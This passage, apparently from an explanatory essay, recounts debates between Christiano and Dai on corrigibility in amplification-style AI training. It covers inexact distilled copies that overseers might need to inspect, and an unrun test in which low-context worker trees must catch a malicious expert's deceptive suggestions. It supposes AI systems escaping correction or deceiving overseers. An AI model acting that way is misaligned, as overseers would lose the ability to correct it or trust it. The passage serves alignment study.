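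Christiano thought the bank example showed a lack of competence that a capable system could probably avoid. He wanted a system that tries to help and never works to escape correction, even if it sometimes misunderstands. He called this property corrigibility, and the *FAQ* likens it to extreme caution about whether one is really helping. Christiano suspected that corrigibility has a simple core that people could teach, and that a system with some of it would want more. The *FAQ* adds that he would be far more pessimistic about the whole plan if this were wrong. Fragments may be enough to pass caution on if he is right, but if Dai is right, the restriction that protects workers from attacks also removes much of the judgment that made them worth copying.

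Dai also noted that even if models learned to answer the small questions exactly, Krueger's problem would remain at higher levels. The distilled models at those levels would still be inexact copies of something that plans, so an overseer would have to look inside them during training.

These exchanges are arguments, and none reports a test on a worker model. One participant in the discussion with Dai suggested a test that Ought could run. A malicious expert would advise an agent in a simulated world, and a tree of workers, each with very little context, would have to catch every deceptive suggestion. The reply was that this would be interesting but there were no plans to do it. A developer could run such a test twice, once with people and once with a model trained on their traces, and compare how many deceptive suggestions each tree missed.
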